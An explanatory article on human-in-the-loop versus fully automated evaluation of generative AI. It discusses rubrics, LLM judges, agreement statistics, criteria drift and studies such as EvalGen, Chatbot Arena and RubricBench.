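# Human-in-the-loop versus fully automated evaluation of generative AI: who controls the criteria and the verdicts

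## Which decisions does an evaluation involve, and who can make them?

Evaluating a generative AI system means giving it inputs, collecting the text, images or code it produces, and deciding how good those outputs are. Developers do this to compare versions of a product, to choose between models and to catch failures before users encounter them. Evaluation involves criteria and verdicts. A criterion is one stated requirement that an output should meet, such as "contains no personal information", and a rubric is a set of criteria that an evaluator uses together. A verdict is a decision that an output passes or fails, that it earns a certain score, or that it is better than another output.

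In a human-in-the-loop evaluation, people make, change or approve some of the criteria or verdicts, and software does the rest. In a fully automated evaluation, no person writes the criteria or checks the verdicts for that run. Full automation became a serious option with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM can draft a rubric and can also act as an LLM judge, giving verdicts on a model's outputs.

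### Why open-ended outputs need criteria

A program can mark a multiple-choice test because each question has one right answer, but a product description can only be better or worse. For years, researchers in translation and summarization dealt with this problem by using BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) calls such formulas efficient but poor at open-ended tasks. For example, if the reference is "This bottle keeps drinks cold all day," the sentence "This bottle never keeps drinks cold all day" contains every word of it but is false. "Fill it with ice at breakfast and the ice will still be there at supper" shares no words with the reference but is a decent line of copy.

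*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) lists factual consistency, organization and instruction following among the qualities that word overlap often misses. Somebody has to name these qualities as criteria before anyone can use them to judge an output.

### Seven decisions behind one pass rate

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a small system that writes shop descriptions from product details and customer reviews, and ran it on 100 Amazon products. They prompted it to write about 200 words, and no more than 300, in Markdown (a simple formatting notation), without links, invented quotations or any mention of the product's weaknesses. Two of the researchers read all 100 descriptions and judged 51 of them good.

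An evaluation score depends on seven decisions: which inputs to test, which criteria to use, how to word them, how to weight them, who gives each verdict, who checks the verdicts, and who may change the criteria.

The first decision is which inputs to use. If the sample held only well-loved products, the reviews would contain few complaints and the rule against mentioning weaknesses would rarely be tested. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) includes this choice in its general form for a measurement task, which is to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that a team that tests only whether an assistant searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything.

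The next decision is which criteria to use. To automate the grading, Shankar and colleagues settled on four: no negative remarks, no links, correct Markdown, and a word limit. None of these covers invented quotations, although the prompt forbade them, so a description with a made-up customer quote could pass. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) makes the general point that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric.

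Even a written rubric leaves some interpretation to whoever applies it. For example, an LLM judge that must answer pass or fail has to decide whether "runs small, so order a size up" is a negative remark or useful advice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this as shifting interpretive authority from the people who wrote the rubric to the model. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), human annotators without the relevant expertise also sometimes strayed from what the rubric's designer meant, partly because the designer could draw on visual cues from community members that the written criteria left out. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly increased agreement between automated and human raters, though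 the effect depended on the subject and the rater.

Weights matter whenever criteria conflict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. Each passes two of the four criteria. If the two criteria that the longer answer passes have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but if the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, so anyone who picks one is adding a preference.

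LLM judges often add a trade-off between criteria without declaring it. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact result of each comparison on five criteria and told them not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted. The models named one anyway in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on violated the instruction in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Reasoning did not make up for a rubric that left the trade-off open, however. Given such a rubric, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed to state the premise behind its choice in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts.

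The people who check verdicts need not be the ones who set the criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had human graders check rubrics from a model and scores from an LLM judge. The graders wrote their own rubrics and scores before they saw the automated ones, which is sensible because seeing a suggested answer first tends to pull a person's judgment toward it (anchoring). They then rated the automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable every time, and the judge's score 96 percent of the time. Someone also needs the authority to revise the criteria, because people change what they ask of outputs as they read them, an effect Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift.

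### Code, models and people as graders

Code suits criteria that a program can compute. Shankar and colleagues used it to check links, Markdown and word count, and used an LLM to check the rule against negative remarks. A fully automated tool that they ran for comparison used code for this rule too, flagging phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". Such a function would fail a description that promises "you won't be disappointed" and pass a complaint that used other words. Code can also be too strict about numbers. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench test, in part because the grader penalized "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95 percent after fixes to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive setup for the model.

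An LLM judge can handle paraphrase and tone. According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), it typically receives the output, the criteria, the form of verdict wanted and sometimes a reference answer. These inputs may lack evidence the judge needs. If a description calls a bottle dishwasher-safe and the product details do not mention it, the judge can only guess whether the claim is true. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides the missing evidence into outside facts and the state of the world after a system has acted. For example, an AI agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the proof is a reservation in a database. Code can query the database, while an LLM judge can do so only if its designers give it tools, which is the approach the survey covers.

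A person who reads only the transcript can't know any better whether the reservation exists, though people can go and check. People can also recognize a fault that no criterion mentions. But they struggle with some simple checks, and participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues had trouble judging whether an output stayed under a word count. Many evaluations therefore combine different kinds of graders. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and AI agents work together, computes whatever it can from the recorded state and uses LLM judges only for the rest. To audit the judges, two human reviewers label a sample independently and a third settles their disagreements.

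### Validity, agreement and kappa

Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality its makers say it measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from the social sciences a distinction between deciding what a concept means and deciding how to measure it. For example, a "good" product description could be one that sells the product or one that informs the buyer. The prompt that forbade any mention of weaknesses used the first definition. Customers could argue about that choice without knowing anything about LLM judges, if someone had written the definition down. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the debate about meaning separate from the debate about measurement because people outside the technical team have little chance to contest a definition that exists only inside a scoring procedure.

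Agreement is easier to compute. It is the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict, and evaluators often check an LLM judge by its agreement with human labels, the verdicts that people have given on the same outputs. Some agreement arises by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that a person and an LLM judge each grade two batches of 100 descriptions:

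| | Mostly good batch | Evenly split batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail | 2 | 42 |
| Person passes, judge fails | 8 | 8 |
| Person fails, judge passes | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the mostly good batch, the person and the judge each pass 90 of 100 descriptions, so they would agree by chance 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The judge caught 2 of the 10 descriptions that the person failed in this batch and 42 of 50 in the other, yet raw agreement is the same for both batches. A judge that passed everything in the mostly good batch would reach 90 percent agreement but a kappa of zero.

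When nearly every verdict is the same, kappa can be low or unstable even though the judges almost always agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) encountered this problem in safety tests, so it reports raw agreement as well. Published comparisons of raw agreement and kappa also need careful reading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. With only two, equally common outcomes, it would correspond to 0.70. Much of the difference between 0.48 and 0.70 probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and their kappa seems to include.

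Checking one model's labels only against another model's can make them seem fairly reliable even when people disagree about them. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60 when they labeled research questions, while people agreed with each other at 0.17.

High agreement also does not establish validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes testing whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and whether it changes when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored 0.319 on the second.

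### From human judgment to full automation

Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, has long needed people to decide which documents are relevant to a query. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, cite one exercise with 50 queries that left more than 86,000 documents to judge. It took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. They drew up a spectrum of ways to share such work between people and LLMs. A later version, in Communications of the ACM's *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, has four levels, which carry over to product descriptions:

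- Human judgment: people read every description and decide, with no more help than keyword highlighting or sorting.
- Model in the loop: people decide, but from material that a model has prepared, such as a summary of the reviews.
- Human in the loop: a model gives a verdict with its reasons and a person accepts or rejects it, or a person steps in only where several models disagree.
- Fully automated: the model decides alone.

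The third level is narrower than human-in-the-loop evaluation as a whole, which also includes people who write the criteria but never see a verdict. The spectrum is a single scale from more human work to less, and an evaluation can be at one point on it for its criteria and at another for its verdicts.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) varied who set the criteria separately from who gave the verdicts. It used material from a 2024 exercise at TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, in which systems searched a collection of web passages and wrote answers to 301 queries. The criteria were nuggets, each a piece of information that a good answer should contain. For a query about African rulers and the triangle trade, one nugget was that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms.

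People controlled both the criteria and the verdicts for 20 of the queries. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, spent about two and a half hours per query writing the nuggets, and then marked which answers contained them. Pradeep and colleagues automated only the verdicts by keeping the human nuggets and having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the answers. Companies also divide the work this way. Anthropic describes how the video-editing firm Descript has LLM graders apply criteria that its product team defined, with periodic human calibration.

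In the fully automated version, GPT-4o wrote the nuggets and marked the answers for all 301 queries. The fourth combination, in which people mark answers against a model's unedited criteria, appeared only in a mixed form. For 36 queries, the model drafted 30 nuggets, assessors spent about an hour per query editing them, and the same assessors then marked the answers without seeing any model output.

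### What people and models each bring

The argument for having people choose the standard is that they know what the description is for, and others can ask them to defend their choice. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that accountable experts decide what matters and models do the high-volume matching.

People are also slow, as the hours at TREC show, and they disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time (a kappa of about 0.41), and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. So when a model's verdict differs from one expert's, it may still match another's.

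Models can grade many outputs and, at fixed settings, give nearly the same verdicts on every run, but the standard behind those verdicts may be wrong. Communications of the ACM warns that a judge would likely favor systems built on the same LLM or a similar one. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above 0.95 across repeat runs even though both strongly favored answers in one position. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this preference, but grading more outputs would not. Where such a preference favors one system over another, it becomes judge bias, an average gap between the judge's score for a system and the score that human labels would give it.

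## Can criteria be fixed before anyone has read the outputs?

Criteria drift, in which people's criteria change during an evaluation, makes it hard for a team that automates an evaluation to write its criteria at the start and leave the rest to software. Shankar and colleagues saw this drift while testing EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers write automatic checks and compare those checks with their own judgment.

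### How EvalGen works

EvalGen starts from the prompt that a developer wants to evaluate. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes criteria for it in plain language. The developer can edit them, delete them or add others, and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should apply each one. Developers who would rather see outputs before thinking about criteria can start by grading at least five.

GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is either a Python function or a prompt for an LLM judge, and it passes or fails an output. EvalGen runs each check on the outputs as soon as the check is ready and throws out any that crash. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. When the developer stops grading, EvalGen keeps, for each criterion, the check that best matches the grades.

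Grading a whole output with one thumbs up or down is quick but loses information. EvalGen treats a thumbs up as meaning that the output meets every criterion, so any candidate check that fails the output drops in the ranking. A thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output broke. If a person rejects a product description for its length, a link check that correctly passes the description appears to have missed a bad output. Four of the nine people who later tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately.

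EvalGen also chooses which outputs the developer grades. Failing a check is stronger evidence of a bad output when most other outputs pass it, so EvalGen scores each output by adding up the pass rates of the checks it fails. It then alternates between outputs with high and low scores so that the developer sees both likely failures and likely successes. In ten trials with 16 grades each, results varied much more with random selection than with this method, but alternating was not consistently better than showing only the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring outputs.

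### Coverage, false failures and alignment

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that a set of checks rejects. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that it rejects. A set rejects an output if any one of its checks does, so adding a check can never lower either number. A developer who keeps adding checks will catch more bad outputs but also reject more good ones.

Shankar and colleagues combine the two numbers into a score called alignment. Their main text describes it as the harmonic mean of coverage and FFR, but that would reward a set for rejecting good outputs. The formula in their appendix uses 1 − FFR, the share of good outputs that the set passes, and this version reproduces their results:

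alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

With coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39, 1 − FFR is 0.61, and alignment is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or 66.5 percent. Failing half of all outputs at random would give an alignment of 50 percent.

### EvalGen against a fully automated tool

The baseline for EvalGen was SPADE, the automated tool that flagged phrases such as "never order" in product descriptions. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) built it on the observation that developers often respond to a bad output by adding an instruction to the prompt. For example, if a film recommendation mentions a user's ethnicity, the developer may add a line forbidding it. SPADE uses GPT-4 to turn each change between prompt versions into candidate checks. A few revisions can yield more than 50 candidates, many of them redundant or wrong. SPADE then uses labeled outputs to find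 the smallest set of checks that reaches a chosen coverage without exceeding a chosen FFR.

SPADE doesn't require anyone to write criteria, but it still depends on people having read outputs. It uses a prompt's revision history, which records what developers noticed in earlier outputs, and labels that someone has to supply. The labeled outputs also affect which criteria it keeps. If every labeled recommendation is under 200 words, a check for that limit catches nothing and SPADE drops it, even though a later recommendation may run to 400. Shankar, Li and colleagues therefore added a variant that tries to keep checks for failures the other checks would miss.

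Shankar and colleagues compared SPADE and EvalGen on the 100 product descriptions and on a medical task, in which a model extracted symptoms, medication and other details from 84 records of doctor–patient conversations without revealing personal information. Two of the researchers labeled every output. SPADE received all the labels, and EvalGen received 16 per task.

| | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
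|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled outputs used | 16 | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| Checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| FFR | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 66.5% | 54.4% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

On the product task, EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE's caught about 24. Both sets wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones, a false failure rate of about 39 percent. The researchers had aimed for a rate of 10 percent, but SPADE found no workable set until they raised the limit to 40. Rejecting 39 percent of the descriptions at random would have caught about 39 percent of the bad ones, and SPADE caught about 49 percent, only 10 points more.

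Human criteria helped much less on the medical task. EvalGen and SPADE each caught 9 of the 27 bad outputs. EvalGen's only advantage was that it used fewer checks, because SPADE had added one for neutral tone and split up the checks for required fields. Both tools' alignment was slightly below that of random guessing, though guessing would also have rejected half of the good outputs.

The same researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and wrote the labels. People's own criteria should predict their grades better than a model's guesses, so the product result is weak evidence that human criteria are better in general. The tools also select checks in different ways, which could account for some of the gap. The comparison still shows that EvalGen, given 16 grades and a few criteria from the people doing the grading, can match or beat a tool that has every label.

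### Nine practitioners and two kinds of drift

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine people who had built LLM products use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The default task was to check a model that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The model's prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how closely the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with "writer's block". Seven participants began with criteria and two began by grading outputs. One of the two who graded first found rules that the prompt didn't contain, and a participant who began with criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

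Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, required the entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. A change like this can raise the pass rate even though the criterion's name stays the same.

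Hashtags caused a different problem. Given a tweet with "#Nike" in it, one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second participant's grades. More grading could not have helped the first participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same wrong interpretation.

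The grades can hide drift. One participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Others changed their earlier grades. Anyone who used the final grades as a standard would see neither the changes nor the doubts.

At the end, participants rated how well the checks aligned with their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria while grading. The study did not measure how much anyone's criteria changed. It also can't show whether the changes would have slowed, because only three participants either went back for another round or stopped because they were satisfied or tired.

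### Discovery or excuse?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine criteria before they judge outputs. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to a court, where new cases raise questions that earlier rulings did not settle.

The study better supports a weaker claim, that outputs help people refine criteria by showing them cases they hadn't thought of. Its participants were refining criteria they had just written or accepted, mostly for a task someone else had given them. Some criteria clearly do exist beforehand. Before any model has written a summary, a hospital knows that the summary should contain no personal information. It may not know, though, how to treat a summary that omits the patient's name but mentions that she is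 the only vet in her village.

Some evidence suggests that the list of criteria can settle quickly. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 practitioners a chat-based tool for scoring texts such as essays and résumés, and most discovered their criteria gradually. The team then built Attune, in which a model compares texts in pairs and derives criteria from the reasons it gives. Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law checked Attune's list, typically added or deleted one or two items, and rarely returned to it.

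The experts spent most of their remaining time changing how the criteria combined into scores. An emergency surgeon, for example, wanted altered consciousness to count for more in an alcohol overdose than in trauma. So the experts had a fairly stable list but were still deciding on weights and thresholds. Anchoring may also partly explain the stability, because every expert saw the model's list before writing their own, and the sessions were short.

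The opposite worry is that criteria revised to fit the outputs will excuse their faults. Suppose 60 of model A's 100 tweets pass a rule that all entities must be proper nouns, and 70 of model B's 100 passed the same rule last month. If the team reads A's tweets and relaxes the rule to "most entities", 80 of them might pass. A would then appear to be 10 points ahead of B, although it is 10 points behind on the only rule applied to both.

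Some benchmarks therefore use only a priori criteria, which are written before anyone sees the outputs. This keeps patterns in one model's outputs from shaping the criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write rubrics from the instruction alone "to prevent post-hoc bias", though they still tested the rubrics on held-out responses afterwards.

A posteriori criteria, which people or models write after seeing outputs, can also miss faults that all the outputs share. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to derive criteria from several responses and exclude any that apply equally to all of them. This makes sense for ranking the responses, but if every product description contained an invented customer quotation, a criterion against invented quotations would be excluded because it would not separate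 them.

On the other hand, seeing alternative responses can help a rubric's author leave out criteria that don't matter. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested rubrics on pairs in which the worse answer was longer or had more elaborate formatting. Rubrics that a model developed by comparing responses were less affected by these features than rubrics written without the comparison.

Changing a criterion after reading outputs can improve the rubric or merely excuse the model's failures, depending on the reason for the change. A rule against invented quotations protects shoppers whichever model wrote the description, so it belongs in the rubric even if someone thought of it only after seeing a model invent one. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" could also be justified if the list's users can easily ignore a stray entry. But if the only reason is that the model seldom gets all of them right, the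 team has lowered its standard to suit the model.

### How far do people's standards move?

The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

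The rise came partly from existing voters becoming stricter. When Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair from the same internet address, cast more than a month apart, they found a rise of 2.30 points a month. Newcomers who joined later also had higher standards and cast harsher first votes.

Voters' preferences between the models changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This kind of drift is therefore a problem for a team that reports a pass rate, but a team that only wants to know which of two systems is better may be fairly safe from it.

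Arena users write their own prompts, and the data didn't include the text, so harder questions could explain part of the rise. But the rise also appeared on easy English prompts, at 1.30 points a month. We can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. The voters also had no rubric, and a written criterion might keep their judgments steadier. The participants with the proper-noun rule became more lenient within an hour of watching one model struggle, whereas Arena's voters became stricter over months in which models improved. Drift can therefore go in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it in advance.

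A smaller study found more inconsistency than drift. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among ideas from an AI system. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10 (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so there may have been no overall shift. Individual ratings were less steady, with a consistency of 0.59 between the two rounds on a correlation-like measure where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of mind. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change significantly.

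This inconsistency matters when a team tunes a system to one round of ratings. Between rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted the AI system's selection of ideas to match the first ratings, and the second batch scored 0.29 points higher. When they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points. They take this as a sign that the improvement was temporary, but the confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real gain is still possible.

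People may also change a verdict because they have learned something about the output. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate conversations with chatbots and to rate 71 of them again, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. That person had wanted accurate answers all along, so a check against the current policy would have helped, but a better rubric would not. The study had only eight participants and a marginal statistical result for trust, so it is better evidence that such reversals happen than of how common they are.

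### Read, revise, regrade, then freeze

Reading a sample of outputs before settling the criteria helps, but the two participants in the EvalGen study who graded first still changed their criteria later, and small samples miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one output out of 20, a random sample of 20 will contain no example of it 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Those two participants looked at between 5 and 10 outputs, and samples of that size would miss such a fault 60 to 77 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once requires 59 outputs.

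The sample should include outputs from every system under comparison. Otherwise the rubric will cover the faults of the system its authors read and omit those of the others. The sample should also stay out of the final test, because the rubric was written to fit those outputs.

Each change to the criteria needs a version number, because small edits can change scores a lot. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a rubric for checking whether summaries matched their sources was revised in a round of self-review, and a note said the revision had "tightened leniency clauses". The share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4 to 54.9 percent. Someone who saw only the two pass rates might think the summarizer had broken, when only the rubric had changed.

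Revisions that drew on human labels did better. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one such revision raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 42.9 to 71.4 percent on a second set of outputs, while the share of unfaithful answers caught fell only from 91.1 to 89.3 percent. A round of self-review then cut the pass rate for faithful answers to 46.4 percent. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) likewise found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. A team should therefore test a revised rubric against human labels before adopting it, even if the wording looks clearer.

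When the criteria change, the old outputs need new verdicts. Rerunning an LLM judge is cheap, but the judge may not apply the change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the answers. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8 percent did with Gemma and 32.2 percent with LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. Stronger judges may do better. A team can check its own judge by picking a few outputs that the edit should affect and seeing whether their verdicts change.

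Human labels also go out of date when a criterion changes. If the team recorded only a thumbs down, it has to reread every output that might have failed on that criterion. If it labeled each criterion separately, it has to regrade only the one that changed. This is a good reason to collect the more detailed labels that EvalGen's users asked for, despite the extra work at the start.

Before comparing systems, the team should freeze the rubric and grade all of them with the same version. If the final run turns up a serious new fault, the team can report it separately, then write a new version of the rubric and regrade every system. Adding a criterion for only one system would repeat the problem with the relaxed proper-noun rule.

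Graders can change how they apply criteria even when the wording is fixed. Zhang, Wang and Chen recommend including repeated items in each round of grading, and the Arena data suggest that this can work. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate each month's drift, then subtracted it from the votes on a given model. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

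A team could do the same by mixing some old outputs into each new batch without telling the graders which they are. Suppose a product's pass rate falls from 76 percent in June to 70 percent in October, while the pass rate for the same old outputs falls from 80 to 72 percent. The graders have become about 8 points stricter, so the product has probably improved by about 2 points. This assumes that the graders became stricter by the same amount on old and new outputs, and that there are enough old outputs that the 8-point drop isn't noise.

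A team may not always want to correct for drift. If customers now expect more, the uncorrected 70 percent better reflects how satisfied they are, while the corrected figure is more useful for judging whether the product has changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

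## Who writes better criteria: experts, users or models?

Once a rubric is frozen, anything its authors left out stays out, so it matters who writes it. EvalGen's comparison with SPADE provided only weak evidence that people write better criteria than models. Later studies have either compared the criteria directly or given the same LLM judge criteria from different authors and counted its correct verdicts.

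### Dietitians, teachers, their clients and five models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians and five mathematics teachers as experts, along with ten lay users. Half of the lay users had received professional dietary advice, and the other half had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each participant worked through three requests to a chatbot. In one, someone trying to cut down on sugar asked whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal was a good choice. In another, a student stuck on an equation wanted hints but not the answer.

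Participants first spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three chatbot answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) went through the same two steps. Szymanski and colleagues sorted the criteria into themes and reported an average count for each theme. Adding up those averages gives the following totals per person or model:

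| | Written before seeing answers | Revised or added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users, mathematics | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Models, mathematics | 25.8 | 17.6 |

Models wrote the most criteria at the start, but theirs were vaguer. For the cereal question, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20 percent of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10 percent for both fiber and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. GPT-4o's criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars and their potential impact, which mostly restates the question.

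The difference matters when an LLM judge has to apply the criterion. For a request about losing weight, a dietitian's criterion ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting by name, while a model's criterion required advice against harmful or unsustainable diets. A judge can apply the dietitian's criterion without knowing anything about nutrition, but to apply the model's, it has to decide which diets are harmful or unsustainable.

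Lay users cared more about presentation. Before seeing any answers, those in the nutrition group wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, compared with 0.4 for the models and none for the dietitians. They also asked for plain language, affordable food and simple steps.

The three groups became more alike after reading the answers, because all of them wrote criteria about features the answers already had. Dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading, and 4.2 each afterward. Teachers went from no criteria about formatting to 1.8. All three groups favored headings, bullet lists and an encouraging tone.

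People also reacted to what was wrong or missing. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion against both. Models tended instead to describe what was already there. Sometimes they contradicted the experts. For the student who wanted hints, a teacher added a criterion that the answer should stop after the first step, while GPT-4o added one that it should break down the next steps.

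### A staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues propose involving each group at a different stage. Experts write criteria from the request alone, before seeing any output that can narrow their thinking. Models, which also see only the request, add routine checks that an answer covers everything the user asked for, and they help people turn vague wishes into testable statements. Lay users contribute during ordinary usability tests, which adds little cost. If the budget allows, experts then return to read outputs slowly and mark errors and omissions.

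Nobody has tested this workflow in practice, and Szymanski and colleagues did not check whether any group's criteria produce more accurate scores. Their results suggest the experts' second visit shouldn't be optional, because the criterion against carb cycling came from an expert reading a bad answer, and a model reading the same answer did not object.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. They date from 2024, and their prompt contained little more than an instruction to create true-or-false criteria for the request, while the people had an interviewer who asked them questions such as what specific information an answer should include. A current model asked the same question would probably offer thresholds too, although someone would still have to check that they were right.

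### The 27-point gap on RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better criteria lead to better verdicts. Their benchmark, RubricBench, has 1,147 pairs of answers, with a human preference for each pair and rubrics that people wrote from the instructions alone. A judge picked the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, or with the human rubric. Random guessing would pick the preferred answer half the time.

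| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between own and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

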